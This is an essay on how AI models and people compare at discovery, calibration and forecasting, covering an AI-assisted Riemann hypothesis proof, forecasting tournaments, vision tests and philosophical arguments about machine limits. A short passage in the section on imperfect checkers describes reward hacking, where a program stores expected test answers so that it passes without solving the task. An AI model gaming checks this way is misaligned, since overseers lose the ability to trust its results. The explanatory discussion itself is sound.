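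These checks still assume that the axioms are consistent and that people have read the formal statement correctly. Both assumptions are very safe here, and mathematicians make them for ordinary proofs too.

An exact checker makes a model's mistakes matter less. The trade-off between discoveries and falsehoods applies to the model's raw output, and a proof checker removes invalid proofs from that output before anyone relies on them. A thousand failed proofs use computing time, but they don't make an accepted proof less certain.

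### Was the proof already in the axioms?

In one sense, Claude and Alpöge found nothing new, because the hypothesis already followed from the axioms. A short program could list every string of symbols in order of length, check each one with a proof checker, and stop when it reaches a proof of the hypothesis. The program needs only the axioms, the rules and the statement of the hypothesis, so in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the proof contains almost no information beyond them.

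The axioms determine the answer but don't give anyone a practical way to find it. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^2000 strings of just 1,000 characters, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so no computer could run that program through them all. Rubinstein's combined check of the shorter proof took five hours.

The proof added the result of a computation. Only a reasoner with unlimited time would have learned nothing from it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that condition. The objection would also apply to every theorem people have proved, so it is no reason to discount this one in particular.

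The statement of the hypothesis must have appeared many times in Claude's training data, always as an open problem. The model could have repeated it, and even guessed that it was true, without discovering anything. The proof was new, and it included many intermediate results that presumably nobody had written down before. It drew on well-known parts of number theory, but no text had combined them in this way.

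De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. McBurnett quotes a related complaint from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". That was a fair description in November. A working guide to the proof that Rubinstein prepared with several AI systems ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

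A checked proof is enough to show that the system reached a truth its data did not state, even if the proof brings no understanding. That lack is still a real loss for mathematicians, because understanding is a large part of what they want.

The objection from the axioms is right that such proofs are limited as evidence. More computation can settle a question only if the answer follows from information the system already has, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a system can discover other kinds of facts, such as whether a casino's dice are loaded.

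### When the checker makes mistakes

Most fields have no checker as reliable as Lean's. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is right, and a test accepts every right proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 proposals, it will accept the right one and about 100 wrong ones, so a proposal that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right. A second test with the same error rate would raise this to about 50% if its errors were independent of the first test's.

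Training can make the problem worse because it rewards any answer that passes the check. A program that stores the expected answers to the test cases gets the same reward as one that solves the task. The more attempts a system makes, the more chances it has to find such a flaw in the check.

Even so, imperfect feedback can be very useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed each experiment and drew conclusions from the results, so it could change course if an idea was wrong. A fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

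Models did much worse when they had to judge ideas without trying them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. If it judged each pair once, it matched about 55 of the 92 labels, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

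The two tests don't isolate the effect of feedback, because they also differ in their tasks and in what counts as success. *TasteVal* scores progress on a problem, while *TASTE* scores agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. Still, the contrast fits the mathematical results, where Claude could try 650 bad ideas about the zeta function because it had ways to detect that they didn't work.

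A forecast about the Riemann hypothesis shows the same weakness. According to Mowshowitz, Claude gave this level of effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Claude could not test that estimate, and it overlooked the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. Human forecasters on the website Metaculus did not do much better. Just before the announcement, they still expected a solution around 2035.

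### From a ranking to a drug candidate

Laboratory experiments can supply facts that computation alone cannot. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 compounds that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. About 5% of the compounds had stopped *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked a library of roughly 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or drug candidates for other diseases.

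The researchers tested the network's 99 highest-ranked compounds, and 51 of them inhibited the bacteria. One, which they named halicin, had been studied as a possible diabetes treatment, and its structure is unlike that of conventional antibiotics. It killed many kinds of bacteria in the laboratory and cleared two kinds of infection in mice, though neither result shows that it would be safe or effective in people.

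The network was wrong about nearly half of its best candidates, and the researchers could identify those errors only by experiment. A laboratory could have tested that whole library without the network, but not the more than 107 million molecules that the network searched next. The researchers chose 23 of those molecules to test, and eight worked against bacteria.

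## How do people and models compare in unfamiliar conditions?

The chemists who found halicin could test a prediction in the laboratory and soon learn whether it was wrong. Doctors and political analysts often get slower or vaguer feedback, and sometimes none. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how accurate people are in such conditions and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In some recent tests, people and models answered the same questions.

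### Human confidence on hard questions

A typical question in this research, from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The participant picks one and states the probability that the answer is right, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Researchers measure calibration over many questions, as they would for a model.

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a late-1970s review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, found that people were usually overconfident, most of all on the hardest questions. In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, people read reports on 12 shares and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but their average confidence was 65%. On tests where people got more than about 80% of the answers right, they tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this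 pattern the *hard–easy effect*.

People also choose ranges that are too narrow. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity. About 40% of the true values fell outside these ranges.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. One explanation is that they keep the same standard for saying "90% sure" when the questions get harder. A classifier makes a similar mistake on blurred photographs if its developer used sharp ones to choose the temperature, the setting that scales its confidence.

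### Is it the people or the questions?

In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that much of this overconfidence came from how researchers chose their questions. Quiz writers like questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Rome, for example, is further north than New York, although it is warmer. Relying on warmth is sensible, because it is a good clue to latitude for most pairs of cities, but it gives the wrong answer to this question.

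In a test of this idea, German students judged which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger. They were right about 72% of the time and 71% confident. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, they were right about 53% of the time and 67% confident. Later studies with randomly drawn questions also found less overconfidence, though it did not always disappear.

This makes the quiz a case of distribution shift. The students had learned from ordinary cases which clues to trust, but the quiz contained far more exceptions. So the old experiments are weak evidence that people are overconfident in everyday life, but good evidence about what happens when exceptions become common.

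A further objection is that random error alone can produce a hard–easy effect in someone with no general bias. Suppose a person's true chance of being right is 60% on half of the questions and 90% on the rest. The person reports the correct figure three times in four and the other figure the rest of the time. Average confidence on the hard questions is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 90% = 67.5%, which is too high, and on the easy ones it is 82.5%, which is too low. Overall, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

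Practice with feedback can improve calibration, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to new tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgements and detailed feedback. Nearly all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The benefits of CALIBER's training on mathematics also carried over only partly to other subjects.

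Weather forecasters get this practice at work, and they find out the next day whether it rained. The review's 1981 summary, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), describes them as "quite well calibrated" and notes that they typically have several years' experience of stating probabilities.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expertise. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces real skill only when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Feeling certain is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

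In *Expertise*, Collins contrasts chess and poker, which are regular in this sense, with the stock market, where the price should already reflect any public clue. Poker is regular despite its luck because good play wins more often over many hands.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about specific cases, they identified signs that the nursing and medical literature had not yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Applying the rules for adults to infants would have been misleading, and the nurses avoided this mistake because they had learned from infants directly.

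Kahneman's early work met neither condition. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about later candidates.

Political forecasting is closer to Kahneman's case. From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 of these probabilities and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts would have scored better by giving each outcome a probability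 of one third. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" didn't happen. Specialists hardly did better in their own field than in others, and simple statistical rules beat them.

Domain expertise also failed to help in a more recent test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts were about as accurate as *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

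People's judgements suffer partly because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their judgements from 11 test scores. The formulas nearly always diagnosed new cases more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. The chess models that outplayed the weak players in their training data benefited from consistency in much the same way when their temperature was close to zero.

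### Forecasting events that have not happened

Forecasting is the best way to compare people with models, because both can give a probability for the same event, and their forecasts can later be checked against the outcome. The main danger is leakage. In 2026, a model may have the result of a 2024 election in its training data or find it with a web search. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on questions first asked in July 2024, but any test on old questions is reliable only if none of the system's sources contain later news.

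Live tournaments ask about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the outcome, though a system can still read the news and look up what other forecasters think. *ForecastBench* (2024), now run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly collects new questions and scores the forecasts once the answers are known. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest from databases of things like share prices.

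*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the first results from 2024, in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it couldn't. By October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had reached 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd.

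In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Because these systems run computations and gather new evidence, their success doesn't show what a model could predict from its training data alone.

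### How much comes from the market price?

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents is roughly a forecast of 36%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do by copying the price shown.

The calculation adjusts for the difficulty of the questions:

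adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score on the same questions + market's average Brier score on all questions

For superforecasters, this is 0.083 − 0.100 + 0.077 = 0.060. ForecastBench publishes the results on a scale from 0 to 100, and the table gives the equivalent Brier scores for August 2026.

| Forecast on market questions | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
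| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 0.235 |
| The same models, given the price | 0.102 |
| The price, copied unchanged | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

Without the price, the test models hardly did better than forecasting 50% every time. With the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was clearly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned this in their written reasons.

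The small gap between the last two rows does not show that the AI system is better. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered entirely different questions. The superforecasters' score has also changed, although they made no new forecasts. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported it as 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI system. The market's average score then got worse as more questions resolved, and the formula adds that average to everyone's result.

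Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute, but some of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, though superforecasters normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

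Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers newer evidence that people can add information to a market price. On the day before the election, superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska. But one national swing can decide many Senate races, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison also included no AI system.

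### The same questions for people and bots

The website Metaculus ran a cleaner comparison in its spring 2026 tournament. It gave ten professional forecasters and many AI bots the same 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so luck on the 99 questions couldn't affect which bots were picked. It then combined each group's forecasts into one forecast per question, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

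For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie. If the professionals gave the true outcome a probability of 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 79%.

The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer.

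Adding more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten. Many of the extra bots were weaker, and correlated errors probably limited the benefit of averaging.

Like the Brier score, these scores combine calibration with resolution, so two teams could tie even if one was better calibrated and the other better informed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) provides some separate evidence on the calibration of human crowds. It describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the crowds' probabilities were systematically too high or too low.

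In 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues compared the confidence of people and older chatbots more directly. Both groups answered trivia questions, predicted the results of football games and the Oscars, and identified hand-drawn sketches, and they estimated their own scores before and after. Both tended to be overconfident, but people were better at revising their estimates after the task. In the most extreme case, a version of Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14. This shows that a model's estimate of its own score can differ greatly from its actual score, but that version is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how large the difference is in current models.

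### Mistakes that forecasters share

People and AI systems both do badly at forecasting AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in early summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. A single 5% forecast proves little, but Alexander also reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The assumption that things usually change slowly works well in most fields but may mislead both groups here. Metaculus even instructed its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo".

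Other weaknesses have been more specific to machines. Alexander reports that about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on *conditional* questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought current systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike with real history, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find that decision's true effect.

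de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, draws on experience as a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He thinks that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but make up for it with research. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. He also lists faults that people share, such as misapplying probability, being too sure of an argument and missing connections. A year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he has changed his mind.

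### Distorted pictures

The earliest careful comparisons of people and neural networks in unfamiliar conditions used photographs. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and three leading networks the same objects in images degraded in 12 ways, such as by lowering the contrast or adding visual noise. People usually coped better than the networks as the images got worse. A network trained on one kind of distortion outperformed people on that kind but still failed on others. For instance, training on images speckled with black and white dots didn't help with another kind of noise that people see as quite similar.

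A year later, the group made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was about 22%. Texture was a good clue to an object's identity in the network's training photographs, but not in the altered images.

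Larger models closed much of this gap. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people. The best models, which had trained on far more images, matched or beat human accuracy on most of the distorted sets. In 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters chose the shape 87% of the time.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal mistakes, so the researchers also measured *error consistency*:

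error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong about it. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In 2021, people's errors were still much more consistent with other people's errors than with models' errors.

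### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Vision is still a weak point for the models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill.

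The researchers asked every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The main score is much stricter. It is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

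A model that fails one version of a question in a family usually gets the other three right, so most failures don't come from a complete lack of the skill. But different models often fail the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, while the other three caused few failures.

Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. Many of the mistakes are small, such as a count that is off by one, and partly hidden objects are a recurring cause. More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with symbols. If the model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

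The best models made fewer mistakes per attempt than individual people did, even though the questions were selected because people could answer them and because some earlier model had failed on them. Four people answered each original question without computer tools, and they were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions. The researchers then removed ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 questions was 90.8%.

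The 86% also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because the participants answered each question only once and never saw the variants. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and the errors were independent, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 21%. Real people would probably do better, because someone who has understood a question once will usually understand it again. Measuring how much better would require an experiment that gives people the repeats and variants.

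The test clearly shows that people and models find different things hard. On the candidate questions, people were least accurate in mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate in vision (84%). On the final questions, models were most accurate in mathematics and rule-following (98%) and least accurate in vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The choice of questions could exaggerate this contrast, since each question had to make a model fail.

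People and models still make some similar errors, in which they respond to a familiar pattern instead of the actual question. When a question mentioned a treaty for an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. In 8% of their wrong answers, the models likewise accepted a false premise or solved the original version of a famous puzzle instead of the altered one they were given.

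### What a fair comparison holds equal

The result of comparing people with models can depend on how much time each has. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for a fifth of a second, to make the task more like a single pass through a network. People who took *Humanity's First Exam* could look as long as they liked and typically needed about a minute per question. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do forecasting research in half an hour that would take him a week. Giving both half an hour would favour the model, while giving both the same research would test their judgement instead.

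Tools matter at least as much. ForecastBench's test models went from nearly useless to moderately good when they received one number, the market price. If only one side of a comparison can see such a number, the result mostly reflects how useful that number is.

Feedback is harder to equalise, because superforecasters earn the title through years of scored predictions, while many participants in laboratory studies have never had a probability judgement scored. A model just trained on checked answers is more like a superforecaster than like those participants. The comparison also depends on which people take part, because superforecasters ranked first on ForecastBench's first leaderboard and the median member of the public ranked second.

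Prior exposure may be the hardest factor to match when comparing people and models. People have seen objects through fog, rain and dirty windows since infancy, so a blurred photograph that is out-of-distribution for a network trained on sharp ones is fairly ordinary for a person. A better test would use a distortion that neither has encountered, give both the same few labelled examples, and ask for a confidence rating with each answer. Even then, no experimenter could remove an adult's decades of visual experience or a large model's exposure to billions of pictures.

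## Do the limits of machines differ in kind from those of people?

More experience could close a gap between a person and a model that comes only from differences in what they have seen. Some philosophers and scientists think that machines also have limits of a different kind. To check their arguments, we count a limit as different in kind if people do not share it and no added data, computation, feedback or equipment would remove it from machines.

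A language model without a camera cannot see whether it is raining, but somebody could connect one. No model can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but neither can a person. So neither limit differs in kind from the limits of people.

The added equipment can't include a person who does the work, or every limit would disappear. One success by a machine refutes a claimed limit, but repeated failures don't show that nothing would help. Anyone who claims a difference in kind therefore needs an argument about how machines work, as well as examples of what they get wrong.

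### Believing against the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that people can believe things their data contradict, and that new knowledge depends on this. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written by then. Nearly all the astronomy in its data would put the Earth at the centre, including Ptolemy's, which accurately predicted how the planets move. Copernicus's book might be there too, but thousands of others would outweigh it. If someone asked about Galileo's view that the Earth moves, the model would repeat the consensus. It would probably rate the popular astrology of Tycho Brahe, a famous astronomer, as more credible than Galileo's view.

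Felin and Holweg call a mismatch between belief and evidence a *data–belief asymmetry*. In their account, a belief that goes beyond the evidence motivates someone to develop a causal theory of how it could be true. The theory suggests experiments, which produce new data. Nothing prompts a system that only predicts from past data to begin this process.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd in 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into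 lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds hold their wings in a turn, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

The 1633 example holds for a system that only imitates text, which repeats popular mistakes, especially at low temperature. But a person who had only those books would probably have put the Earth at the centre too, as most scholars did. Galileo also had a telescope, through which he had seen moons circling Jupiter. He differed from the imaginary model partly because he had new evidence and the equipment to collect it, and the test allows machines to have both.

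The Wrights disagreed with the experts more than with the data. Birds had already shown that something heavier than air could fly, and LeConte's limit concerned animals that fly by muscle power. The brothers also studied the records of earlier attempts closely.

People also don't have to believe in an idea to test it. Suppose an inventor gives a flying machine a 5% chance of working, the experiment costs $1,000, and success would be worth $100,000. The expected return is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000, five times the cost, so even an inventor whose beliefs match the evidence exactly should run the experiment. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing someone is to act on it, but that willingness also depends on what the person stands to gain.

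They acknowledge that they picked flight as an example because it succeeded, and that it is hard to tell a delusion from a belief ahead of its time. Many people have believed just as firmly in perpetual motion. Stubbornness can keep someone experimenting for longer, but the Wrights learned which of their ideas were right by testing them in a wind tunnel.

Hunter (2024), in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, replied to an earlier draft of the paper, first pointing out that a prompt can make a model take an unpopular position. Claude 3 Sonnet said that an ordinary table is not conscious, but when he told it to answer as a creative scientist, it said that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This shows that a model can produce ideas that go against its data, but not that it can do the much harder task of picking an unlikely idea worth pursuing.

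Hunter's other reply is more convincing. He argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a system that can learn which word should come next might also learn which action should come next. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that cannot act on its environment cannot gain new knowledge about it, so they disagree about what happens once the model can act. By 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments in AI research more efficiently than the experts recruited for comparison.

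The comparison with children is harder to answer. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. A leading language model of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as many. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people, so the counts aren't fully comparable, but the gap is still enormous. This is a difference of degree, because machines can make up for it with more data. It matters most where more data don't exist, as at the start of an epidemic.

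Felin and Holweg don't claim a difference in kind as the test defines it. They say that machines cannot imitate human causal reasoning "at least presently", allow that future systems might, and credit other living things with similar abilities. Their stronger claim, that a language model cannot go beyond what its inputs cover, is false in mathematics, as the proofs of 2026 show.

### Seven differences

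*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a language model as taking a random walk from one token to the next, guided by probabilities learned from text. It then divides human judgement into seven stages and names a difference between people and language models at each.

| Difference | People | Language models, in this account |
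|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from their senses and the people around them | Start from text |
| Parsing | See a situation with objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Remember events and know how objects and minds behave | Store associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Consider what would happen if something changed | Rely on correlations |
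| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake and answer for mistakes | Predict text, with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences depend on equipment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model reading a transcript may miss a threat that anyone in the room would have heard in the speaker's voice. A person reading the same transcript wouldn't hear the voice either, and engineers can give a model a microphone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that models with cameras and microphones still don't explore the world with a body. But engineers can supply a body too, however skilled the model is at controlling it. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of robot bodies, including a real four-legged robot.

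Parsing depends on how engineers encode text. A tokenizer can split "therapist" into "the rapist", but a model that reads single letters avoids that mistake. Developers can also add memory. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call memory, tools and document search "partial mitigations" because they lower error rates without giving a model beliefs or understanding.

They cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations. These results fit the evidence on shortcuts, but they don't show that models never represent causes. GPT-5.5, for instance, worked out the rules of the F = mv world, and the theorem that adaptable agents need a causal model applies to both people and machines.

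The evidence conflicts with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim about metacognition, that language models have no internal signal of uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many base models are well calibrated when they answer directly. In their account, this calibration requires a model to predict its own answer. A model must produce some output, but the output can be "I don't know". Models' uncertainty signals become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, as human confidence often does.

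The remaining two differences, motivation and value, are unlike the others because more data would not obviously give a model aims of its own or make it responsible for its mistakes. But it isn't clear that a system needs either to find out whether a compound kills bacteria.

### A person in a society and a model on its own

In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object to how Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare people with models. The person in the comparison has a body, a history, colleagues, instruments and institutions, while the model has been stripped of its tools, its sources and the people who check its output. Some of the contrast therefore comes from which resources each was allowed to keep.

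They also think the comparison idealises people. People often reason from correlations, misjudge their own confidence and defend their beliefs with reasons that are not why they hold them. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch these errors. Astronomers learn from telescopes even though a telescope does not perceive anything in the way an astronomer does.

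To show how much the setting matters, Cabitza and Colombo describe two clinicians who use the same language model. One asks it questions directly. The other uses a system that finds the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must verify and sign each statement before it enters the medical record. The second arrangement should be much more trustworthy.

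This is a good reply to anyone who judges the whole arrangement by the model alone, but it doesn't settle whether the model's limits differ in kind, because a person does the final checking in the better arrangement. A fair comparison would give outside help to both the person and the model, or to neither. A person with no books, instruments or colleagues would discover very little. The proper counterpart of a scientist would be a model with sensors, a laboratory and other systems to criticise its work. In mathematics, models that work with a proof checker are already a partial counterpart.

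### Inventing a hypothesis

Zahavy's argument doesn't depend on leaving out tools. He builds it on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. Pneumonia causes shadows on X-rays and this patient has pneumonia, so the patient's X-ray will show a shadow.
- *Induction* draws a rule from cases. These patients had pneumonia and their X-rays showed shadows, so pneumonia causes shadows.
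- *Abduction* proposes an explanation. Pneumonia causes shadows and this X-ray shows one, so the patient may have pneumonia.

Choosing pneumonia from a list of known diseases is an easy kind of abduction, and medical classifiers already do something like it. Zahavy is interested in the hard kind, in which the explanation is not on any existing list. In early 2020, for example, doctors had to propose a virus that no textbook described.

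His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity matched the measurements almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof and realised that they would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. These thought experiments led him to the *equivalence principle*, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally.

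Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even catch the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon a nearly correct version in 1913, which delayed the theory by two years. But he thinks it could not have come up with the assumptions, because it has never felt anything fall. He extends this argument to systems with tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, because they need a score to optimize and Einstein had none.

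### Did Einstein have nothing to go on?

Einstein did have a clue in the data. In Newton's theory, an object has an inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, on which gravity pulls. If g is the strength of gravity, the object falls with

acceleration = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

The theory doesn't require the two masses to be equal, but experiments had shown that they match to about one part in a billion. This match is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Newton's followers could treat it as a coincidence.

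*Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012) reports that Einstein first tried the natural route, which was to extend special relativity to cover gravity, but the results did not fit Galileo's law that all bodies fall alike. He suspected that this law could lead to a deeper understanding of gravity, and it guided him to the equivalence principle. So Einstein did have an error signal, even though Newton's predictions were fine. It came from the clash between a well-measured fact and the most obvious way to combine two theories. A system that only reduces prediction errors might miss such a clash, but one that looks for contradictions between theories could find it. Zahavy himself thinks it plausible that an AI could find such contradictions.

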